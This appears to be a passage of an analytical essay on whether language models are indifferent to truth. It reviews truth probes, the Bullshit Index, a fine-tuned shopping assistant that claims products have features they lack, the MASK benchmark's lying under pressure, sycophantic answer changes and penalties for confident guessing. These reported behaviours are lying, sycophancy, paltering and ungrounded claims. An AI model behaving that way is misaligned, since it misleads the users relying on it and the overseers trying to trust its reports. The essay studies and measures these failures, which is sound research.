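As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether it is true. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes a probe that needs especially little data and computation. It uses fifty labelled examples to find the average shift in activations that accompanies a correct answer. A single multiplication then scores how far a new answer lies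 in the direction of that shift.

The experiments by Marks and Tegmark that Williams and Bayne cite used directions of this kind. According to a later paper, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the directions are reliable mainly when a model only has to recall a fact. They fail when the model has to compute and store intermediate results to tell whether a statement is true. Probes on the early layers may also pick up surface features of the wording. Instructing the model to assess correctness changed the directions considerably and could make the probes more general.

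In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction can serve for different kinds of truth. They used true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within a fiction, and ethical judgements. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta had fine-tuned for conversation. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and also worked well on the other four.

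Probes trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies. To collect examples of these lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with an invented user who claimed relevant expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a sycophantic lie. A probe trained on all the kinds of example together did well on each of them, so the model does seem to contain some general signal that the narrower probes missed.

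Fine-tuning appears to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on these lies in the version of the model that had only learned to predict text, but 0.62 in the conversational version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this reorganisation may help explain why conversational models are more sycophantic.

A model that changes its answer in this test may not be lying. Someone who abandons her answer after a person with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with her may have changed her mind. If the model's internal assessment changed along with its answer, the new answer still matched its assessment, and a probe that found no lie was right. The probes may therefore have missed lies, or there may have been none to find.

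A probe can also find information that the model never uses, just as a doctor can estimate a patient's age from an X-ray of his hand even though the hand doesn't use that information. To find out whether a signal matters, researchers change it and see whether the output changes. When Ying and colleagues shifted the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Shifting them along the most general direction made its performance slightly worse. This is evidence that the model uses some of the specific signals, but Ying and colleagues conclude that the general signal may play no part in making its output truthful.

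### The Bullshit Index

In *Machine Bullshit*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues propose a measure of how far a model's statements depend on its beliefs. For each statement they need two numbers. The first, *p*, is the probability that the model gives to the statement's being true. The second, *y*, is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. They then calculate:

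Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

*r* = (mean *p* where *y* is 1 − mean *p* where *y* is 0) ÷ (standard deviation of *p*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *r* is the correlation between belief and claim, and *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true. An index near 0 means claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated.

Suppose a model's beliefs in six statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which have a standard deviation of 0.311. If it claims the first three are true and the others false, its mean belief is 0.8 for the statements it affirms and 0.2 for those it denies, a difference of 0.6. So *r* is 0.6 ÷ 0.311 × 0.5, or 0.96, and the index is 0.04. The table gives this result and four others for the same beliefs.

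| Pattern of claims | Claims, in order of belief | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms what it believes | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Alternates | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Affirms what it disbelieves | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.96 | 0.04 |
| Denies only the least likely | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Affirms everything | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | None | None |

The index gives a systematic liar the same score as a sincere speaker, although the sign of *r* distinguishes them. The equal scores fit Frankfurt's account, because a liar has to keep track of the truth.

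The index works less well for the last two rows. A model that affirms everything is clearly indifferent, but the index has no value for it because there are no denied statements to average. The model that denies only the least likely statement has an index of 0.42, although its claims depend entirely on its beliefs. It affirms anything that it thinks is at least 20 percent likely, so it claims far more than its evidence supports. That is a serious failure of warrant, but it isn't indifference. The index can therefore rise because a model has lowered its threshold for affirming statements, even if its claims depend on its beliefs as much as before.

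### A shopping assistant before and after training

Liang and colleagues used 1,200 imaginary shopping scenarios, called Marketplace, to test the effect of fine-tuning. In each scenario, a customer who wants a particular feature asks an assistant about three products. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant also has a list of each product's features. Each scenario has three versions, in which the list shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that the product lacks it, or doesn't include that information. A second model classified what the assistant claimed about that product.

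Researchers compared two small Llama models before and after fine-tuning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often each assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Information given to the assistant | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
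| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In one scenario, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, and the cheapest one's feature list didn't mention it. Before the fine-tuning, the assistant said this feature wasn't clearly specified and recommended a different microwave. Afterwards, it said all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

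The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers also compared the assistant's claims with its answers when asked directly whether the product had the feature. They conclude that fine-tuning left the model uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. This is the best evidence so far of a model that has information about what is true but makes claims that largely don't depend on it.

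Even so, the fine-tuned models were not completely indifferent. Llama-3-8b still claimed the feature about 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it didn't. Because the model now said yes most of the time, part of the rise in the index may reflect a greater general tendency to say yes. The raw percentages are easier to interpret. When the list had no information about a feature, the assistant had no grounds for claiming it, but it did so more than 80% of the time.

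The researchers' measure of belief is open to question. They asked the model whether the product had the feature, allowed only yes or no as an answer, and took the probability of its first token as its belief. When the list doesn't mention the feature, the sensible answer is that there is no way to tell, but the model couldn't give that answer. The judge that classified the assistant's claims did have an option for uncertainty. Liang and colleagues accept that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty, and they consider the index most suitable for simple assistant tasks.

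These results are also hard to generalise. The fine-tuned models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded customer satisfaction measured before customers could find out whether the product met their needs. The experiment shows the effect that kind of reward can have, but developers who also reward correct answers may not get the same result.

The researchers also calculated the index for two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on scenarios in which an assistant has to promote something with a known fault. Both models scored close to the maximum, at 0.987 and 0.952. These figures are much less informative than the Marketplace results, though they look worse. The researchers used only scenarios in which the assistant was told about a fault, so it presumably believed in the fault nearly every time, and beliefs that hardly vary can't correlate with anything. They also counted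 silence about a fault as a denial. The results table lists a correlation of −0.48 beside GPT-4o-mini's index of 0.952, but the formula turns −0.48 into 0.52, so at least one of the figures seems to be wrong.

Besides the index, *Machine Bullshit* counts four forms of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. All four became more common in Marketplace after the fine-tuning, and paltering rose the most, by 57.8 percent. Another model did the counting. When 1,200 people judged a sample of replies, they barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with the majority in 70 to 90 percent of cases, but a majority verdict means little when individual judgements vary so much. This weakness affects the counts but not the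 index, which doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of what sounds like bullshit.

### Saying one thing and answering another

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call a model accurate if its beliefs are true, and honest if it doesn't contradict them. A model that gives a wrong figure it believes to be right is honest but inaccurate. If it knows the right figure and gives another, it is dishonest, even though it counts as accurate.

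The benchmark contains 1,500 examples, each built around a statement with a known answer. One concerns the poverty rate in the United States in 2020, which was 11.4 percent. The procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt that puts pressure on it to state something false, for example by casting it as a spokesperson with an interest in denying the truth.
2. They ask it about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no matters they add two indirect questions. If its answers are consistent, they treat them as its belief.
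3. Another model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares them. If the claim made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

In the published results for ten well-known models, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6 percent of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. No model was openly honest in more than 46 percent of examples. In the rest, the models lied, avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

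Part of that second correlation may come from the scoring. A model with inconsistent beliefs can't be scored as lying, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so they have more opportunities to be scored as lying. The main honesty score also counts every evasion as honest. A model that told the truth in 30 of 100 examples, lied in 30 and evaded the question in 40 would score 70 percent. This is reasonable for counting lies, but it doesn't show how often a model tells people what it believes.

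There is some evidence that the test picks out real contradictions. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous reply had been true, its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 percent of cases. On a sample of 150 examples, scores based on human labels matched the automated scores 86.4 percent of the time.

However, not every contradiction is a lie told to the user. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods and to generate disinformation. A person who writes false copy for a client may be doing something wrong, but she isn't telling the client that the copy is true. The client will present it as true. Cases in which the model deceives its user are better evidence about its own assertions.

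It is also unclear whether these models are liars or bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense. In many of these examples, the prompt makes it plain which false statement would serve the purpose, so a model, unlike a liar, could produce it without using its belief. *The MASK Benchmark* shows that models can make false statements despite their beliefs, but not that their beliefs guide those statements. Either way, a model can have a stable answer to a question and state the opposite.

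Most of this evidence concerns models from early 2025 or before. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, keeps a leaderboard based on unpublished examples. But *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post about a planned replication, reports that only a few of the models released since the paper came with a MASK result. So it is largely unknown whether the leading models of 2026 contradict themselves under pressure as often as their predecessors did.

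### When the user claims to know

Pressure can be much milder than an instruction to deceive. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) showed seven models 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset. Each model saw each statement in three versions, in which the user claimed to know that it was correct, to know that it was incorrect, or not to know either way. A model that follows its own signal should give the same verdict each time.

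Most models' verdicts shifted toward the user's view to some extent. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by more than 35 percent when the user endorsed the statement and fell by nearly 30 percent when the user rejected it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception, because its accuracy rose in both cases. Oddly, most models changed their verdicts less often on statements they had judged wrongly when the user expressed no view.

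Lee and Chowdhary also found that calibration was best when the user endorsed the statement and worst when the user rejected it. The difference was about 68 percentage points for o3-mini and about 15 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This finding adds less than it seems to, because a model could produce a large difference just by agreeing with the user, with no change in its confidence. Every statement in the test is true, so a model that always agreed would be right every time the user endorsed the statement and wrong every time the user rejected it. If its confidence stayed at 85 percent, its calibration error would be 15 points in the first case and 85 in the second, a difference of 70.

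A user's claim to know something is arguably evidence, as it would be between people, and would justify some loss of confidence. But it is weak grounds for reversing a verdict, since the user in this test gives no reasons. A model that changes its answer as readily for a mistaken user as for a correct one is responding to the user rather than to the facts.

### Broersen's disconnect

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that such failures are not just the result of poor training. He thinks chatbots can reasonably be said to have knowledge in the way a book does, but that this knowledge never guides what they do in conversation, and that more training can't change this.

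Broersen's main example is chess. A chatbot can recite the rules perfectly, including obscure ones, and play fairly well, then suddenly make an illegal move. It wouldn't do this if the rules it recites were guiding its play. He thinks the recital and the moves come from different patterns in the training texts, one in books about chess and the other in records of games. Similarly, a chatbot may apologise for a mistake and then repeat it, because training has taught it to apologise when a user complains.

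He supports this with a thought experiment:

1. Suppose developers trained a model on texts that all misstate the rules of chess but report games played by the correct rules.
2. The model would learn both patterns. It would recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones.
3. Nothing in the training would detect the conflict, because predicting the next token never requires a comparison between what a text says and what it does.
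4. So when an ordinary chatbot's moves agree with the rules it recites, the recited rules aren't the cause of the moves. They agree because the people who wrote the training texts knew the rules and followed them.

The conclusion in step 4 seems too strong. The experiment shows only that predicting text doesn't guarantee a connection between knowledge and behaviour, so some models may still form one. If most training texts come from people whose actions fit their beliefs, a model might predict those texts better by using the same internal information for both. Experiments like those of Marks and Tegmark, in which changing an internal signal changed the model's answers, could test whether it does. Some models also write out their reasoning before answering. If a model writes down the rules before choosing a move, those rules are part of the text it continues and can affect its choice.

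Broersen himself similarly accepts that the instructions a company places at the start of a conversation are knowledge on which the chatbot's behaviour is based, though he thinks they create further disconnects elsewhere.

His argument is also less relevant to bullshit than its title suggests, because he exempts truth-telling. We learn what a chatbot knows from its factual statements, so he thinks there is no separate body of knowledge that they could fail to match, and he assumes we can take them at face value. He also denies that models can lie, because the training texts contain their authors' lies and mistakes without distinguishing them, and because lying requires mental acts he thinks models can't perform. He treats bullshitting as a similar commitment, made without any view about whether the claim is true, and sees no reason to attribute that to models either.

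Results from *The MASK Benchmark* cast doubt on whether we can take a chatbot's statements at face value. A chatbot might give one figure for the poverty rate when asked neutrally and another when playing a spokesperson. Both are factual claims, but they can't both reflect its knowledge. We would naturally give more weight to the neutral answers because they are consistent. But then the chatbot's other statements can conflict with those answers, and that conflict can also affect whether it tells the truth.

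### Moore's paradox in models

A model might follow its signals more reliably if it understood what assertion requires of a speaker. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of G. E. Moore's absurd sentence: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Someone who asserts this presents herself as believing that it is raining, then denies that she believes it.

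The study tested eleven open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model judged whether sentences from an imaginary speaker called Robin made sense. There were 200 sentences like Moore's, 200 ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and 200 contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often and the contradictions least often, with the Moorean sentences in between, as people do. Rewording the Moorean sentences didn't raise their acceptance rate, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

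In a new version of the scenario, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. This makes sense, because someone who reads a line aloud doesn't vouch for it. When the models reasoned before answering, they accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often in this setting than when Robin asserted it. The increase for ordinary sentences was only 6 points, so the models were apparently responding to the difference between reading and asserting.

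In the second half of the study, Zheng and colleagues asked how the models reach these judgements. They described twelve situations that differed in Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. In one task, a model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation. In the other, it read a sentence and rated how likely each situation was. If a model interprets speakers by considering what they would say, its answers to the two tasks should match. Most models' answers did not. Even when the models reasoned first, they rated many of the situations in which they had judged that Robin would not say the Moorean sentence as possible explanations of why she had said it. The share ranged from 27 to 58 percent, depending on the model family. In one analysis, the written reasoning of Claude Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name more than 89 percent of the time.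 The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

They also report that most of the models predicted that Robin would follow a belief norm. If her evidence showed that a glass walkway was safe but she didn't believe it, the models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe. The models rated what Robin was likely to say, not what she ought to say, so their answers needn't conflict with Lackey's view, on which a creationist teacher properly asserts what the evidence supports and not what she believes. Someone who accepted Lackey's norm could make the same prediction, because a person who is convinced that a walkway is dangerous will probably say so, whatever the inspectors have found.

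The study used sentences made from English templates, and larger commercial models might do better. Zheng and colleagues also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its judgement. A more basic limit is that the test concerns Robin's assertions, not the model's own. A model could pass every part of the test and still claim that a microwave has a button when nothing on the list supports it.

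### Degrees of indifference

The claim that models contain no signal of truth is hard to defend for simple factual questions. Hicks and colleagues could accept that models contain such a signal and still say that ChatGPT doesn't care about truth, since a pattern of activations isn't an attitude, but the example of the talking smoke alarm is a problem for that reply. Critics who define bullshit by how a system works need to show that whatever signal the system has doesn't affect its statements.

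Some models can be called indifferent to truth. The shopping assistant resembles the librarian who ignored the history open on her desk. It had the list of features, but after the fine-tuning it told most customers that the product had the feature they wanted, even when the list showed that it didn't. It seems fair to call this bullshit without settling whether the assistant has a mind.

The same experiment counts against making the charge about all chatbots at all times. The model claimed that a product had a feature it lacked in about 12 percent of cases before the fine-tuning and 68 percent afterwards. Hicks and colleagues would class everything both versions produce as bullshit, which leaves no way to describe what the training made worse. It is more informative to say how far a particular model's statements depend on its internal signal, on which questions, and under what pressure. A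 model might be quite dependable about capital cities when the user expresses no opinion, and close to indifferent when it is selling a microwave oven.

A low degree of indifference wouldn't show that a model's answers have warrant. Its internal signal might be strong for 1908 only because many small-town libraries opened around then. If a chatbot prints "1908" for that reason, its answer matches that signal and its Bullshit Index could be close to 0, but it has no information about when this library opened.

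## How to test for failures of warrant separately from failures of truth

To catch a guess such as "1908", a tester has to examine what the answer is based on, not just whether it matches the model's beliefs. Most tests of language models only count right answers, so they don't check this.

### Two models with the same accuracy

In a hypothetical test, two chatbots, A and B, answer the same 100 factual questions, and the tester knows the right answers and the grounds for every reply.

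| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with adequate grounds | 65 | 30 |
| Right by luck | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong, despite adequate grounds | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong, without adequate grounds | 10 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Answers with warrant | 85% | 32% |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two models, even though B had no adequate grounds for 68 of its answers. B was still right on 40 of those, which could happen if most of the questions had only two plausible answers. On a new set of questions with five plausible answers each, a guess would succeed about one time in five. If both models had adequate grounds as often as they did before, and those grounds were as good as before, A would get about 68 right and B about 44.

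The errors also need different remedies. Most of A's errors resemble the "1917" that came from a misprinted register, so A needs better sources, or a second source to compare with the first. Training A to abstain more wouldn't help much, because the 20 wrong answers may look no different from the 65 right ones when A gives them. B answers far too many questions without grounds. Nearly all of its errors resemble "1908", where it should have said that it didn't know. If both models withheld every answer that lacked grounds, A would be right on 65 of the 85 questions it still answered, or 76 percent, and B on 30 of 32, or 94 percent, because B's sources are better.

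In practice, testers have to infer a model's grounds for its assertions. They can do this in several ways, each of which assumes a somewhat different idea of warrant.

### Penalties for confident errors

On the simplest view, an answer has warrant if it was likely enough to be right. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a reliabilist view of this kind in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, writing that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding or intentions, provided that it reliably tracks the truth. If so, a tester doesn't need to look at sources. She can choose a scoring rule under which a model does best by answering only when it is likely to be right.

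*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual scoring rule favours guessing over admitting ignorance. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so even a poor guess can't lower the score. A model with no information about someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of guessing it, so a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

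Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On the tenth, WildBench, other models grade each reply from 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. Developers use scores like these to choose between models and training methods, so they may favour whichever model guesses more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no answer that a model could find, so more capable models won't remove the incentive to guess.

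Models also have many occasions to guess. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate of models that have only learned to predict text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training texts appear there exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the texts contain no mistakes. A birthday printed in a single obituary fits no pattern a model could learn, whereas the capitals of countries appear so often that models rarely get them wrong. The proof doesn't show that errors are inevitable in a finished chatbot, since developers can train it to abstain.

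The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question itself. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, and *L* the penalty if it is wrong. Then:

expected score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Abstaining scores 0. If the tester wants models to answer only when *p* is above a threshold *t*, then answering and abstaining should be worth the same at the threshold. So *t* − (1 − *t*) × *L* = 0, which gives:

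*L* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. On average, a guess with a 60 percent chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, while an answer with an 80 percent chance scores 0.2. A threshold of 90 percent needs a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 as the penalty for 75 percent, which must be a slip, because its formula gives 3.) Examiners have also used such penalties on people, as in earlier versions of the American SAT.

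Counting abstentions separately can reverse a ranking of models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table apply penalties to the models' percentages.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
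| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Average score, penalty of 1 | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| Average score, penalty of 3 | −0.46 | −2.10 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, although it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. The researchers then told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now answered almost every question, getting 21.8 percent right and 76.7 percent wrong. The extra answers covered roughly 62 percent of the questions but raised its accuracy by less than 6 percentage points, so only about one in eleven of them was right, compared with more than four in ten of its earlier answers. This is good evidence that it had abstained mostly on questions it couldn't answer, rather than at random.

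The same study tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention a penalty. The percentages of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of one point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
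|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced right answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. Without the check, all four models had negative average scores when the researchers announced a penalty of 3 or 9. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

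Agreement between two answers is only weak evidence that the model has grounds for them. A model that produces "1908" because it is a typical year for a library may well produce "1908" twice. The penalties have a similar limitation, because they depend on whether an answer is right rather than on whether the model had grounds for it. The model loses three points for the misprinted "1917", which it had grounds to give, and gains one for "1911", which was a lucky guess.

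If models A and B answer all 100 questions, each scores 40 with a penalty of 1 and −20 with a penalty of 3, so the penalty alone doesn't distinguish them. Their scores differ only if they respond to the penalty by abstaining. If both withhold their ungrounded answers, a penalty of 3 gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 24. But a penalty of 1 rewards B for giving its 68 ungrounded answers, because 59 percent of them are right and withholding them would lower its score from 40 to 28.

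Measuring calibration error instead doesn't solve this problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could be wrong every time and still have no calibration error if it gave each answer a confidence of 0 percent.

### A good score without grounds

A higher threshold would discourage B's guesses, but not a guess with very good odds. Suppose a course accepts one applicant in 100. Someone asks a chatbot whether her friend got in, and it replies flatly, "No, she didn't." The chatbot has the acceptance rate but no information about the friend. With a threshold of 90 percent, the reply has an expected score of 0.99 − 0.01 × 9, or 0.90, close to the maximum. Yet the user could reasonably complain if she learned that the reply was based only on the acceptance rate, as the ticket holder could in Williamson's lottery case.

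Raising the threshold further makes things worse. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, "Your ticket did not win" has a 99.9999 percent chance of being true. If a newspaper misprints one football result in 10,000, a result it prints has a 99.99 percent chance of being true. Any threshold that excludes the lottery statement therefore also excludes the football result, although most people would let a reader of the newspaper state the result but not the lottery outcome. So if Williamson is right about lotteries, no penalty can separate answers that have the grounds required for assertion from those that don't.

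Lackey and Douven accept that their weaker norms permit lottery assertions, and a user deciding only whether to send flowers may need no more than the odds. The chatbot could also have said, "Almost certainly not, since the course accepts one applicant in 100", which would have been useful and proper. But the scoring rule gives this reply the same mark as the flat "No". Kalai and colleagues say that their division into right, wrong and no answer is deliberately simple, and they would like evaluations to handle hedged answers too.

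### Whether the cited sources support the claim

The friend's rejection letter would give the chatbot what the odds don't. On this second idea of warrant, a claim needs evidence that someone can produce and inspect, as *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* required for every flat claim. Marchal and colleagues similarly call for technical systems that record where information came from. A tester can check an answer's citations in four steps:

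1. Divide the answer into separate claims.
2. Check that every cited source exists.
3. Open each source and judge whether it supports the claim.
4. Count the claims that have support and, separately, the citations that hold up.

Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims about a library and gives a citation for eight of them. Six of the cited pages support the claims, one describes a different library, and one doesn't exist. Then 60 percent of the claims have a supporting citation, and 75 percent of the citations support their claims. The tester needs both figures, because a chatbot that made ten claims and cited a good page for only one would score 100 percent on the second.

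The second step catches failures like one that Kalai and colleagues report. They asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year, and two named the wrong university. These errors are slightly puzzling, because researchers advertise their work and its titles tend to appear many times in training texts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

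Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, offers the related explanation that training on text preserves the general patterns of a practice, such as what a citation looks like, better than particular quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. If that is right, errors in these details should fall sharply when a system can look up records.

Looking up records introduces new failures, which the third step should catch. Reynolds lists an out-of-date index, a passage that the software has cut in half, and a passage that matches the wording of the question but doesn't contain the answer. In these cases a page appears under the reply without contributing anything to it, which Reynolds calls decorative retrieval.

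A citation can support a chatbot's answer even if the chatbot didn't base its answer on the source. Suppose a chatbot guesses "1911", then searches for a page about the library that contains this year and finds the library's own history. The source exists and supports the claim, but the chatbot would have answered "1911" without it, like the librarian who ignores the history open on her desk. A version of Lackey's norm would require the chatbot to give its answer because of the evidence, and reading the cited page can't show whether it did.

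The test is also too strict about some uncited claims, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and too lenient about poor sources. A page can support a date even if it is on a joke website or was copied from another chatbot, so a tester has to judge the quality of a source as well as what it contains.

### Whether the answer follows the evidence

On this third idea, warrant requires the right kind of connection between evidence and answer. A tester can find out whether an answer depended on a source by changing the source and asking again. The table shows three ways a chatbot might respond to altered versions of the library's history.

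| Page given to the chatbot | Uses the page | Ignores the page | Uses the page, but guesses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with 1911 | "1911" | "1911" | "1911" |
| Date changed to 1913 | "1913" | "1911" | "1913" |
| Date removed | "The page doesn't say" | "1911" | "1908" |

All three chatbots give the same correct answer from the original page, with the same citation. Their answers differ only on the altered pages. The last row matters as much as the middle one because a chatbot can read sources faithfully and still invent a date when they give none.

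Philosophers have proposed similar conditions on knowledge. Robert Nozick argued in 1981 that a person knows something only if her belief is sensitive, meaning roughly that she would not hold it if it were false. Others prefer safety, which requires that she could not easily have been wrong, given how she formed her belief. The lottery assertion clearly fails the sensitivity test, because the acquaintance would have said the same thing to the winner. The chatbot's answer about the friend fails too, because it would have said "No" even if she had got in. It is harder to decide whether these claims are safe. They would very rarely be wrong, but very little would have to change for a losing ticket to win.

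Safety and sensitivity are conditions on knowledge, so a false answer such as "1917" fails both automatically, and testing for them directly would again confuse warrant with truth. A tester can apply them to the chatbot's method instead. To test something like safety, she can reword the question, run it several times and ask about neighbouring libraries. A chatbot that relies on the county register will get most of those libraries right, although it was wrong about this one, while a chatbot that guesses will get most of them wrong. To test something like sensitivity, she can change the page and check whether the answer changes with it. She can't change when the library opened, so she also has to establish that pages of this kind usually match the facts.

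Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, ran a large set of such tests on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They started from the Bayesian idea that evidence *E* supports a hypothesis *H* if it makes it more probable:

P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*)

A model that respects evidence should become more confident when it receives supporting evidence and less confident when the evidence conflicts. Irrelevant material should not change its confidence. The researchers gave the models genuine evidence, the same evidence with the meaning of its sentences reversed, and evidence for some other question. They also wrote passages that reached the right answer by luck, for instance through a guess or a vague memory. For arithmetic, these passages were solutions with faulty working but a correct result. The table gives GPT-4o's results on 200 trivia questions and 200 arithmetic problems.

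| Evidence supplied | Trivia: right | Trivia: stated confidence | Arithmetic: right | Arithmetic: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 91.5% | 24% | 92.4% |
| Genuine | 96% | 93.3% | 97% | 99.1% |
| Conflicting | 86% | 86.6% | 16.5% | 88.3% |
| Irrelevant | 93.5% | 87.8% | 19.5% | 89.0% |
| Right by luck | 99% | 89.5% | 54% | 83.0% |

The arithmetic results are the most striking. Without a worked solution, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 73 percentage points, but its stated confidence fell by only about 7 points. Its confidence hardly depended on the evidence, so a user who saw only the answers would have had little warning that most of them were unsupported.

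The trivia results illustrate why accuracy is a poor guide to grounds. GPT-4o was most accurate when someone else's guess supplied the answer, slightly more so than when it had genuine evidence. Its stated confidence was a little lower with the guess, but Kim and colleagues found no significant difference overall in stated confidence between no evidence and evidence that was right by luck. Both models are now old, and models that reason before answering should find school arithmetic much easier. Repeating the procedure on current models would be more useful than relying on these figures.

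Such results can be hard to interpret. GPT-4o answered 86 percent of the trivia questions correctly even when the passage contradicted the right answer. It was not relying on the passage, but it may have had good grounds from its training, and marking it down for resisting a falsehood would be unfair. A person who has heard the same thing from two honest witnesses will also keep her belief if one of them changes his story. Testers can partly avoid this problem by asking about invented libraries, which a model can't have learned about in training.

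A test also shouldn't give the best mark to a chatbot that follows every page. Such a chatbot would repeat whatever date it found, much as Quinn would believe anything Kevin told him. A fair test should therefore include both good and bad pages, and check that the chatbot follows only the good ones.

Sensitivity may also be too demanding. In an example from Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes it will soon be in the basement. She would still believe this if the bag had caught on something, yet when it falls as expected, she seems to know where it is. Similarly, a model trained last year and unable to search would still answer "Paris" if France had moved its capital this morning. But Paris is still the capital, and it would be odd to say that the model has no grounds for its answer.

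### Inherited and live correction

In the case of Paris, people have corrected maps, textbooks and each other over many years, and a model trained on the resulting texts inherits the effects of those corrections. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. A system has live answerability if a new mismatch between its answers and the facts can still affect what it produces. On this approach, warrant depends on the routes by which facts can correct an answer. Reynolds assesses the model together with any documents, tools or human reviewers active for the task.

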